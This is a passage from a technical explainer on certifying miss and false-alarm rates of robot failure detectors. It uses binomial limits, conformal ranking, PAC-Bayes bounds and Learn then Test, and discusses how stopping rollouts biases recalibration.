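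Simulated or induced failures can also help engineers rank detectors, as long as they compare the detectors separately on each kind of failure. Suppose detector A misses 5% of drops and 40% of wrong objects, and detector B misses 15% of each. If 80% of the failures in a test set are drops and the rest are wrong objects, A looks better, with a miss rate of 12% against 15%. If the proportions are reversed, A misses 33% and B still misses 15%. A detector that is better on every kind of failure is better for any mix of those kinds.

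Artificial failures can show that a detector's miss rate is high even if they don't cover every kind of failure. Suppose a detector misses 90% of induced wrong-object failures, and real ones are no easier to detect. On LIBERO-X, where 37% of failures involved the wrong object, the detector would miss at least 33% of all failures, even if it caught every other kind.

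## Certifying a miss rate from a small number of failures

A few dozen failures are enough to put an upper limit on a detector's miss rate, with no assumption about how failure scores are distributed. If engineers have already fixed the threshold, they can run the detector on the failures and count the misses. Otherwise, they can rank the failures' scores and use the ranking to set the threshold. In both cases, the failures must be like the ones the robot will have in use.

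### Testing a threshold fixed in advance

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is p, and engineers test it on m independent failures that they didn't use for training or for setting the threshold. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution, so

P(at most x misses) = Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to x,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures out of m. This probability falls as p rises. If the test produces x misses, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to δ.

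With δ = 5%, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at or below the limit. They are wrong only if the true miss rate had less than a 5% chance of producing as few misses as the test did. Whatever the true rate, this happens in at most 5% of tests.

If the detector catches every failure, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^m = δ, and the limit is

1 − δ^(1/m).

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) points out that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 doesn't show that a warning system misses fewer than 5%. A system that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate from such a test is 9.5%.

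The table gives the number of failures needed to certify four miss limits at 95% confidence.

| Misses in the test | 20% limit | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Engineers have to choose a row before the test, and the smallest test is the hardest to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 failures. It has a 44% chance of missing at most one of 93, and a 55% chance of missing at most two of 124. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chances of passing these three tests are 55%, 76% and 87%. A detector only slightly better than the limit will therefore usually fail, although it meets the requirement.

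The same method works for larger tests. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, the wrist-camera detector missed 14 of 320 failures, or 4.4%. If those failures were independent and drawn at random from the ones that occur in actual use, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 6.8%. But the researchers chose how many failures of each kind to include, so the limit wouldn't apply to a robot with a different mix of failures.

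The same table works for the early miss rate, with late alarms counted as misses.

### Setting the threshold from failures

If the threshold isn't fixed yet, engineers can reverse the ranking method used for successes. Let β be the highest acceptable miss rate.

1. Run the detector over each of m failures and note its highest score.
2. Sort these maxima from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌊β(m + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
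4. Use the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score reaches or exceeds it.

The detector misses a new failure only if the new maximum is below the k-th smallest old one. That means taking one of the lowest k of the m + 1 places in the ranking. If the failures are exchangeable and no two maxima are equal, the argument used for successes gives

P(miss) = k / (m + 1) ≤ β.

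Ties can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm.

The method needs k to be at least 1, so m must be at least 1/β − 1. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 failures, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. With 19 failures and a 5% limit, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 maxima, and a new failure scores below all of them with probability 1/20.

The calculation doesn't use successes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the robot fails. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, and the results hardly changed. Engineers can therefore collect extra failures without collecting proportionally more successes, as long as the failures remain representative.

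The guarantee also holds for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. On the mis-sorting arm described earlier, whose failures score exactly like its successes, a threshold with a 5% miss rate would raise alarms in 95% of successes.

### Driver warnings, grasping and drones

Luo and colleagues applied this kind of calibration to a warning system for drivers. An existing model predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the system computed a safety score from their predicted distance to the driver's car, giving more weight to vehicles in its path. The researchers set the threshold using situations that had turned out to be unsafe.

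The experiments used two collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and one from Lyft. Because trajectories within a scene are correlated, only one was drawn at random from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

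In the grasping test, a simulated robot tried to pick up synthetic objects, and the safety score was a neural network's predicted chance of success. With a 5% miss target, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised alarms in 11% of successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of failed grasps and raised alarms in 4% of successful ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system raised alarms in 90–95% of successful grasps.

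Their rounding is slightly more cautious than the method above and adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the bound. With exactly 19 failures and a 5% target, their recipe always raises an alarm. They suggest collecting about 1.5/β − 1 failures, which is 29 for a 5% target.

They also prove that too few failures make false alarms unavoidable. If a rule uses only the rank of the new score among m failures, and guarantees an average miss rate of β for every possible distribution of scores, its false-alarm rate is at least

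1 − (m + 1)β.

With nine failures and a 5% miss limit, the detector would have to raise alarms in at least half of successful rollouts. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for rules that use the scores themselves.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same failures for training and calibration, which normally makes the miss rate look too low. A person watches a robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and the system stores the robot's state at that moment. During later runs, the system raises an alarm when the robot comes within a distance r of any stored state. To set r, the method measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others, so that no failure helps to detect itself. With 25 failures and a 20% miss limit, r is the 21st smallest of the 25 distances.

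In one simulation, a drone flew among obstacles that its controller had no information about and crashed in 52% of the demonstrations. With warnings calibrated on 25 crashes, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision, though the system often had to raise an alarm. The proof counts an alarm raised in the same state where a person would have stopped the robot, even though that may be too late to help. Feldman and colleagues suggest storing a state from several steps earlier if the robot needs time to react.

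### Why 19 failures give an average and 59 a certificate

As with successes, the 5% guarantee from 19 failures is an average over calibration sets, so the one threshold the engineers install may miss more than 5% of failures. A certificate with 95% confidence requires that at most 5% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose miss rate exceeds the limit.

When the threshold is the lowest of the maxima from m failures, its miss rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^m. The reasoning is the same as for a threshold at the highest of 19 successes. With 19 failures and x = 5%, that probability is 0.95^19, or 38%. With 59 failures, it falls to 4.8%, so 59 failures are enough for the certificate.

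A threshold at the k-th smallest maximum misses k − 1 of the calibration failures. The chance that its true miss rate exceeds β equals the chance of k − 1 or fewer misses in a test of a detector with miss rate β. Engineers can therefore also use the table of required failures to choose the rank. With 93 failures, they can certify a 5% miss rate using the second-lowest maximum, and with 124 they can use the third-lowest.

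| Failures | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% | Miss rate exceeded with 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest maximum | 5% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 59 | third-lowest maximum | 5% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 59 | lowest maximum | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 124 | third-lowest maximum | 2.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The certificate usually causes more false alarms than the average guarantee, because it requires a lower threshold for the same set of failures. With 59 failures, the average guarantee allows the threshold to be set at the third-lowest maximum, while the certificate requires the lowest.

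The appropriate guarantee depends partly on who bears the risk. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee on the average miss rate is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If the company installs the same threshold in 1,000 robots and that threshold happens to have a high miss rate, every robot will have that miss rate.

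They play down this concern, saying the miss rate varied little between their random splits. But the reported variance at a 4% target on the Lyft data is 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of unsafe test examples, but the result still doesn't show that an individual threshold's miss rate will be close to its target.

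Luo and colleagues also overstate how many failures high confidence requires. They say the number is proportional to 1/β², based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. At β = 5% and 95% confidence, this gives about 600 failures even if the detector misses none, while the exact binomial calculation gives 59. With no misses, the exact number grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so the certificate needs about three times as many failures as the average guarantee.

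The difference between an average and an individual guarantee matters in other fields too. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study fast models that replace slow engineering simulations, for example in aircraft design. They argue that an average guarantee loses much of its relevance when the calibration set is small, and propose a guarantee for the single calibrated predictor that an engineer has.

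### PAC-Bayes bounds

Engineers can also get a high-confidence limit as part of training the detector, without a separate set of test failures. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) does this with PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data.

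They start with a probability distribution over neural networks, called the prior, which they train on one set of simulated environments. They then adjust it using N further environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those environments,

average error on new environments ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N),

where KL measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the prior. The bound holds for every adjusted distribution at once, so the researchers can look for the one with the lowest bound without invalidating it.

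The basic bound covers false alarms and misses together, so when failures are rare, it can be low even for a predictor that misses all of them. In a toy example by Farid and colleagues, 12.5% of cases are failures, and the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts failure, which gives it a total error of 12.5% and a miss rate of 100%. They therefore derive separate bounds for the two error rates, which also let them give misses more weight in training.

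In one experiment, a drone had to avoid obstacles using depth images. The researchers trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and computed the bound from another 10,000. The drone's policy failed in 25% of environments in a standard setting and 51% when some obstacles were hidden behind others. In these two settings, the certified limits on the predictor's total error were 12.8% and 15.4%, and its error rates in simulation were 10.1% and 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures. On their own, 11 caught failures would only support an upper limit of 24% on the miss rate.

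In a second experiment, a robot arm picked up mugs using three policies of different quality. The limits on total error ranged from 8.7% to 14.2%, and the error rates in simulation stayed below them. On the real arm, the predictor for the middle policy was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above its 13.0% limit. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials and differences between real and simulated images may explain the excess.

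The method needs a lot of data. With N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the square-root term adds at least two percentage points to the training error, even if the distribution hasn't moved from the prior. With N = 59, it adds at least 22 points. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore suit engineers with a good simulator better than those with 59 real failures. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that policies with a success rate such as 99.9% may require very many training samples.

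They also compared their approach with conformal prediction on a version of the toy example, setting a 5% error limit and repeating the calibration on many datasets. With conformal prediction, the average error met the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it. This matches the ranking calculation, in which about two in five thresholds set from 19 failures miss more than 5% of failures. A conformal threshold with a stricter rank would also have kept the share of predictors over the limit low.

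### What invalidates a certificate

Choosing a threshold from the failures is safe if the engineers fix its rank in advance, but adjusting several thresholds to the same failures is not. Suppose a robot does ten tasks and the engineers have six failures from each. They set each task's threshold at the lowest of its six failures' maximum scores. The detector catches all 60 failures, and treating this as an ordinary test would give an upper limit of 4.9% on the miss rate. But a new failure has a 1/7 chance of scoring below all six earlier failures from its task, so the expected miss rate is 14%.

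Adding failures until the detector passes also weakens the certificate. Suppose the engineers start with 59 failures and stop if the detector catches them all. If it doesn't, they continue to 93 and accept one miss, then to 124 and accept two. Each step uses a correct number from the table, but a detector with a 5% miss rate has about a 9% chance of passing at one of them. To check twice and keep 95% confidence, the engineers could plan to accept no misses in 72 failures and, if that check fails, at most one in 110. A detector with a 5% miss rate has at most a 2.5% chance of passing each check.

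Correlated failures can have a larger effect. Suppose 60 failures come from 12 sessions, five from each, and the detector catches either all five or none. If it misses 5% of failures overall, it has a 54% chance of catching all 60, compared with under 5% if the failures were independent. Catching all 60 then counts as only 12 independent results, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 22%.

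A new policy can invalidate the certificate even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose each failed rollout's highest score is drawn from a normal distribution, and the threshold misses 5% of failures. If retraining the policy lowers those scores by one standard deviation, the miss rate rises to 26%. New tasks can have a similar effect. Podolinsky and colleagues certified limits on the early miss rate with exact binomial tests, correcting for the number of thresholds they tried. The limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but in only 57% to 90% of runs on unfamiliar ones, depending on the target.

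### The price of a limit for each failure mode

An overall miss limit of 5% allows a detector to miss every failure of a rare but dangerous kind. Engineers can rule this out by certifying each failure mode separately, but each mode then needs its own sample of failures. Certifying a 5% limit for each of five modes takes 59 failures per mode, or 295 in total, if the detector misses none of them.

Each of those five certificates has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. For 95% confidence in all five together, the engineers need 90 failures per mode (the same number as when choosing among five detectors), or 450 in total.

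The failure modes aren't equally common either. Even if all five were, collecting at least 59 failures of each would take about 340 failures on average, because some modes would reach 59 before others. Rare modes take much longer. The next table takes the shares of four failure modes that Podolinsky and colleagues found on LIBERO-X and applies them to an arm that does 1,200 rollouts a week and fails in 2% of them.

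| Failure mode | Share of failures | Failures of all kinds needed to get 59 | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 37% | 160 | 7 weeks |
| Stuck or no progress | 14.1% | 420 | 17 weeks |
| Not opening or closing a container properly | 4.7% | 1,260 | 1 year |
| Pressing a button or knob without effect | 1.5% | 3,930 | 3 years |

The LIBERO-X data include only about 59 failures involving a container and 19 involving a button or knob. On the real arm, failed grasps were the only failure mode with at least 59 examples. In the surgical-robot study, catching all 20 simulated failures of one kind would give an upper limit of 14% on the miss rate, and catching all 10 real ones would give a limit of 26%.

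Engineers can collect fewer failures by setting strict miss-rate limits only for modes where a miss could hurt someone. With a 5% limit for two dangerous modes and 20% for three harmless ones, they need 160 failures, compared with 295 if all five modes have a 5% limit, at 95% confidence for each mode. They could induce the rare failures, provided the detector scores them like real ones. They also have to define the modes before they see which failures raised alarms. Otherwise, they could draw the boundaries so that the misses fall into a mode they don't certify.

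If a single threshold has to meet the miss-rate limit for every failure mode, it can't be higher than the lowest threshold that any mode requires. The failures that look most normal then determine how many false alarms there are. In return, a 5% limit on every mode keeps the overall miss rate at or below 5% even if the mix of modes changes.

### Failures unlike those collected

A certificate covers future failures that come from the same source as the calibration failures, including rare modes that happened to be absent from the sample. The limit on the overall miss rate allows for their absence, but the detector may miss every failure of those modes.

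The limit doesn't cover failure modes that appear only after the test failures were collected. Suppose a supplier changes its packaging, and boxes that slip from the gripper come to account for 10% of all failures. If the detector misses all of these and 5% of the others, its overall miss rate is 14.5%. Testing on more of the old failures wouldn't reveal this. The engineers would have to notice the new failures, collect examples and test the detector again.

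## Setting one threshold that meets both error limits

Engineers who have recordings of both successes and failures can calculate two thresholds for a detector's score. The successes give the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm limit, and the failures give the highest one that meets the miss limit. If the first is higher than the second, no threshold on that score meets both limits.

The table lists the highest scores in ten successful and ten failed rollouts.

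| Rollouts | Highest scores, sorted |
|---|---|
| **Successes** | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| **Failures** | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 |

Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold, and the engineers will accept at most one false alarm and one miss in these recordings. No threshold meets both limits, because it would have to be above 6 to limit false alarms to one and no higher than 5 to limit misses to one. At a threshold of 6, there are two of each.

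A better score would separate successes from failures more. If each rollout's highest score is normally distributed, with the same spread for successes and failures, the two means must be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart to keep both error rates within 5%. At 2.5 standard deviations, a threshold with 5% false alarms misses about 20% of failures.

Some scores separate failures from successes well. In one comparison in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while its competitor caught 95% with 6% false alarms. On a real robot's stove task, the best of the detectors that the researchers had fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few rollouts, the 95% upper confidence limits are about 56% for the miss rate and 47% for the false-alarm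 rate.

More data would narrow those limits and might show that a suitable threshold already exists, but it can't remove a real overlap between the scores. With a million recordings from the two normal distributions 2.5 standard deviations apart, the engineers would only be more certain that no threshold keeps both errors below 5%.

Engineers could also loosen one limit. Weighting the two errors, as Farid and colleagues do in training (for example, 0.3 for false alarms and 0.7 for misses), can help them choose a compromise. But if the scores overlap too much, any compromise will still exceed at least one of the original limits.

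### Sending uncertain rollouts to a second check

Engineers can keep both thresholds instead of choosing one. The robot stops when its score reaches the upper threshold, set from successes, and continues while its score is below the lower one, set from failures. If the score falls in between, a person or a second program checks the rollout.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, analyse classifiers with a separate error limit for each class. A case that could plausibly belong to two classes gets both labels. In an example with three classes, a 20% error limit for each class leaves a gap where no label applies. At 5%, the gap disappears and large areas have more than one label. Sadinle and colleagues note that a gap can mean the classes are separated well enough to allow stricter limits. For a failure detector, any threshold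 inside the gap would meet both limits.

*Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) explicitly aims to minimize the overlap while limiting each class's errors. This suits a robot whose operator has little time to check rollouts, because a score with good average accuracy can still leave many of them in the uncertain zone.

When failures are rare, most rollouts in that zone are successes. Suppose the running example's scores follow the two normal distributions, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the engineers set both limits at 5%.

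| Highest score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the upper threshold | 49 | 16 |
| Between the thresholds | 147 | 3 |
| Below the lower threshold | 784 | 1 |

With only the upper threshold, the detector would miss four failures in 1,000 rollouts. Checking the uncertain zone could catch three of them, but someone would have to examine 150 rollouts. The number of checks could be higher, because a score may pass through the zone on its way to the upper threshold.

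The 5% miss limit now means only that at most 5% of failures trigger neither a stop nor a check. If the checker misses a third of the failures in the zone, the overall miss rate is about 10%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* makes no claim about the combined performance of STAC and its vision-language model, because it treats the model as a black box, and leaves joint calibration to future work.

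### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a general way to certify several error limits at once. It applies to a failure detector with a false-alarm limit α and a miss limit β.

1. Choose the two limits, a list of candidate thresholds and an acceptable chance δ of issuing a wrong certificate.
2. For each candidate, count the false alarms, a, in n successes and the misses, x, in m failures.
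3. Calculate a p-value for each limit. For false alarms, this is the probability that a detector with a false-alarm rate of exactly α would raise a or fewer false alarms in n successes. For misses, it is the same calculation with β, x and m.
4. Keep the larger of the two p-values.
5. Accept the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing many thresholds.
6. Use any accepted threshold. If there are none, abstain, meaning that the procedure issues no certificate.

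Using the larger p-value means the engineers don't have to divide δ between the two limits. A threshold that causes too many false alarms can pass only if its false-alarm p-value is small, which is unlikely however well it does on misses. The same argument applies to a threshold that misses too many failures.

The next table shows three candidates tested on 50 successes and 50 failures, with limits of 20% for false alarms and 30% for misses.

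| Threshold | False alarms | p-value | Misses | p-value | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 19% | 4 | 0.02% | 19% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.9% | 8 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.1% | 13 | 33% | 33% |

All three thresholds have false-alarm and miss rates below the limits in these recordings, but only the middle one is far enough below both. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates, so with δ = 10%, each of the three has to pass at 3.3%. The middle threshold does, but if it were one of 40 candidates, it would have to pass at 0.25% and would fail.

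Fixed-sequence testing can avoid this penalty. Engineers order the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data, test each one at the full level δ, and stop at the first that fails. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

With two limits, however, a sequence that begins at either end usually stops immediately, because the lowest thresholds cause too many false alarms and the highest miss too many failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

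With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold meets both limits, so the engineers can pick the one that catches the most calibration failures without weakening the certificate. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, this kind of error control doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor failure score makes the procedure more likely to abstain, but the probability of issuing a wrong certificate is still at most δ.

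The candidates can also be pairs of thresholds, or complete systems that include a second check. Engineers would run the whole system on each calibration rollout and count its errors, so they wouldn't need to know how the parts interact. A person could do the second check, if they judged the recordings as they would judge live rollouts.

Certifying limits on two kinds of error doesn't necessarily limit misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier that could either reject an image as unfamiliar or give a list of possible labels. They certified limits on how often it rejected familiar images and how often its lists omitted the right label. The classifier also rejected more than 99% of images from another collection, but they only measured this rate and did not certify it. All 8,000 calibration images were familiar, so they could not support a limit on how often the classifier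 accepts unfamiliar ones.

### What VLA-TuG could certify

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test to calibrate VLA-TuG on the simulated LIBERO-X benchmark. They did 14 runs, varying which tasks they held out or how they divided the remaining rollouts. Each run used 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration, with δ set to 10%. Only alarms at or before the failure onset counted as detections.

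The table shows five of the paper's seven false-alarm limits. "Early detection guaranteed" is one minus the certified limit on the early miss rate. Measured rates are averages over the certified runs.

| False-alarm limit | Early detection guaranteed | Runs certified | False alarms, seen tasks | Early detection, seen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% |
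| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% |

The certified detection rates are low for a safety device. Even with alarms allowed in 20% of successes, the detector can miss up to 65% of failures, or catch them too late, and still meet the certified limit. The measured rates are considerably better because a threshold must beat its limits by a wide margin to pass. At the 20% limit, it could raise at most four false alarms in 66 successes or seven in 90, and had to catch about half of the calibration failures early.

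The number of certified runs depends partly on how the researchers chose the detection targets. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest detection target that at least half of the runs could support. A result of 7 out of 14 is therefore not evidence that a new calibration set has a 50% chance of passing. More runs might have passed with a lower detection target.

Both limits held on seen tasks in all seven certified runs. On unseen tasks, where no guarantee applied, the 20% false-alarm limit held in five of the seven runs (71%) and the 35% detection limit in four (57%), so both held together in at least two runs and at most four. Some runs also shared the same unseen tasks, with only ten different sets across all 14 runs. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore describe the percentages as trends, not precise rates.

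### Comparison with calibration on successes

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated with two success-only methods. Max-score gives a constant threshold, and functional gives one that varies over the rollout. On seen tasks, the max-score threshold met a 20% false-alarm target in 57% of runs and the functional threshold met it in 79%. On unseen tasks, each met it in 21%. Learn then Test looks much more reliable, with 100% on seen tasks and 71% on unseen ones.

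Those figures compare different sets of runs, though. The success-only methods always return a threshold, so their results include all 14 runs, while the Learn then Test results include only the seven it certified. The detector probably separated successes from failures best in those seven runs. A fairer comparison would also give the success-only results for the same seven.

A success-only target applies only on average, so individual runs will often exceed it. But Learn then Test targets 90% confidence in each certificate, so its thresholds are stricter, which is visible in the measured rates.

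| Method and false-alarm target | Runs | Seen tasks: false alarms / early detection | Unseen tasks: false alarms / early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, 20% | 7 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |
| Max-score, 20% | 14 | 19.2% / 72.9% | 37.2% / 61.8% |
| Functional, 20% | 14 | 18.0% / 54.4% | 30.7% / 47.0% |
| Max-score, 10% | 14 | 9.3% / 53.4% | 15.6% / 35.3% |

A max-score threshold with a 10% target performed almost the same as a Learn then Test threshold with a 20% limit. Much of the apparent robustness on unseen tasks therefore seems to come from a stricter threshold, which engineers could also choose using successful rollouts alone. But the success-only methods can't certify a detection rate or abstain when the detector is too poor to meet both limits.

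### Why no run passed at a 10% false-alarm limit

The correction for testing many thresholds explains much of the failure at 10%. VLA-TuG's calibration tested 181 candidate thresholds in sequences from 40 starting points, so the correction divides δ = 0.1 by 40, which gives each sequence a level of 0.0025.

If a threshold raises no false alarms in n successes, its p-value for a 10% limit is 0.9^n. To pass, the p-value must be below 0.0025, which requires at least 57 successes. The runs had 66 to 90. With 78 or fewer, a threshold could pass only if it raised no false alarms, and with 79 or more it could raise at most one.

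The same threshold also had to catch enough failures. Certifying even 10% early detection from 100 failures requires catching at least 20 of them early, so a run could pass only if at least a fifth of its failures scored higher than all, or all but one, of its successes.

Engineers with a single score could use a less demanding procedure, because successes and failures are separate recordings. They would set the threshold from the failures, at a rank that gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is within its limit. For early detection, they would rank the failures by their highest scores up to onset. They would then use the successes to test, at the 5% level, whether that threshold also meets the false-alarm limit. The two 5% chances of error add up to the same 10%.

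This procedure can certify a 10% limit with only 29 successes if none of them triggers a false alarm. With 66 successes it allows two false alarms, and with 90 it allows four. Some of the 14 runs might have passed this way with a low detection target. But the engineers get only one attempt, so if the threshold fails on the successes, they can't raise it slightly and test it again on the same recordings.

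### What the precision bound depends on

Limits on both error rates also give a lower bound on precision. Substituting the worst allowed rates into the precision formula gives

precision ≥ π(1 − β) / (π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α),

where π is the failure rate. At the 20% false-alarm limit, β is 65%, and about 58% of LIBERO-X rollouts fail, so the bound is 70.7%. Podolinsky and colleagues present this figure as telling a practitioner what an alarm means.

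On the arm in the running example, which has a 2% failure rate, the same limits guarantee only that the detector catches 7 of 20 failures, and they allow it to raise 196 false alarms. The precision bound falls to about 3.4%, compared with 2% for alarms raised at random. Whatever the failure rate, these limits guarantee only that an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.75.

The bound also depends on an estimate of the failure rate. On seen tasks, the bound held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, it held in 80% of certified runs at the 40% false-alarm limit and 70% at the 50% limit. Podolinsky and colleagues say that using the unseen tasks' own failure rate removes most of the misses. But while this raised the share to 100% at the 40% limit, it lowered it to 60% at the 50% limit, so total misses across the two limits only fell from five to four.

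### What labelled failures make possible

Learn then Test always abstains if the calibration data contain no failures. There are then no misses to count, whatever the detector's miss rate, so the p-value for the miss limit is 1. With labelled failures, engineers can certify a detection rate, or find out before deployment that the data don't support the one they want.

Abstention can result from too few recordings, even when the detector is good enough. Suppose the best threshold raises one false alarm in 20 successes and the limit is 10%. A detector with a true false alarm rate of exactly 10% would raise one or none in 20 successes 39% of the time, so the engineers may just need more recordings. If the best threshold raises 40 false alarms in 200 successes, a rate of 20%, they need a better score or a looser limit.

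The engineers should decide beforehand which pairs of limits they will try and divide δ among them, rather than loosen the limits after an abstention until a threshold meets them. With five pairs and an overall δ of 10%, each pair would get 2%.

The certificate still covers only failures like those in the calibration set. In the seven runs certified at the 20% limit, early detection fell from 58.1% on seen tasks to 37.0% on unseen ones, and a new failure mode could reduce it further. Engineers who wanted to certify a detection rate for a new task alone would start with no failures from that task, and Learn then Test would abstain until they had collected enough.

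## Recalibrating after alarms have stopped the robot

Once alarms can stop the robot, engineers lose some of the data they need to check the detector, because they can't tell whether a stopped rollout would have succeeded or failed. The running example avoided this by letting every rollout finish, even if an alarm sounded.

### What a stopped rollout hides

Suppose the engineers now let alarms stop the arm. With the detector that catches 80% of failures, they see 65 stops in 1,000 rollouts and 4 failures among the 935 that finish. They can't tell that 16 of the stopped rollouts would have failed and 49 would have succeeded.

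The failure rate is 0.4% in the completed rollouts, although the true rate is 2%. Because none of these rollouts raised an alarm, the detector appears to miss every failure and to raise no false alarms.

| Stopped rollouts that would have failed | Failure rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 65 | 0.4% | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5 of 65 | 0.9% | 44% | 6.1% |
| 16 of 65 | 2.0% | 20% | 5.0% |
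| 65 of 65 | 6.9% | 5.8% | 0% |

If c of the stopped rollouts would have failed, the miss rate is 4 / (4 + c), which lies between 5.8% and 100%. Running the arm ten times as long would give about 650 stops and 40 observed failures, but the range would be the same.

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with results above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test appear to catch a larger share of cases than it does. With the robot, engineers learn the outcome only when there is no alarm, so the detector appears to catch a smaller share of failures than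 it does.

Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to the unverified patients with the same result. The engineers can't use it for the arm yet, because they haven't verified any of the rollouts with alarms. They can still trust the failure rate among silent rollouts, 4 in 935. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the disease rate among patients with a given test result stays unbiased if that result alone decides who gets checked.

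In machine learning, the same difficulty is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on this problem, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. A detector with a fixed threshold is an extreme case because it stops every rollout that exceeds the threshold, so no completed rollout can stand in for the stopped ones.

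Counting every stop as a failure gives a detector the lowest miss rate the data allow, 5.8% in the example. It also makes the labels unreliable as training data. Of the 69 rollouts labelled as failures, 49 would have succeeded, and a detector trained on those labels would learn to repeat the earlier detector's false alarms. The practice is better suited to grading a policy cautiously. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for policies on real robots, counts an operation that triggers a safety stop as a failure. When an operator ends an episode, it records only that the unfinished attempt would have taken longer than the time observed.

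### How recalibrating on completed rollouts lowers the threshold

Stopped rollouts also distort the false-alarm limit. Suppose the engineers regularly collect 99 new successes and reset the threshold to the 95th smallest of their maximum scores, while the detector still stops the arm at the old threshold. The new calibration set contains no success that scored above the old threshold, so the new threshold is always lower.

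The first threshold lets 95% of would-be successes finish, on average. The second lets through 95% of those, or 90.25% of the total. After r calibrations,

expected false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95^r.

| Calibrations | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 980 would-be successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 96 |
| 5 | 23% | 222 |
| 10 | 40% | 393 |

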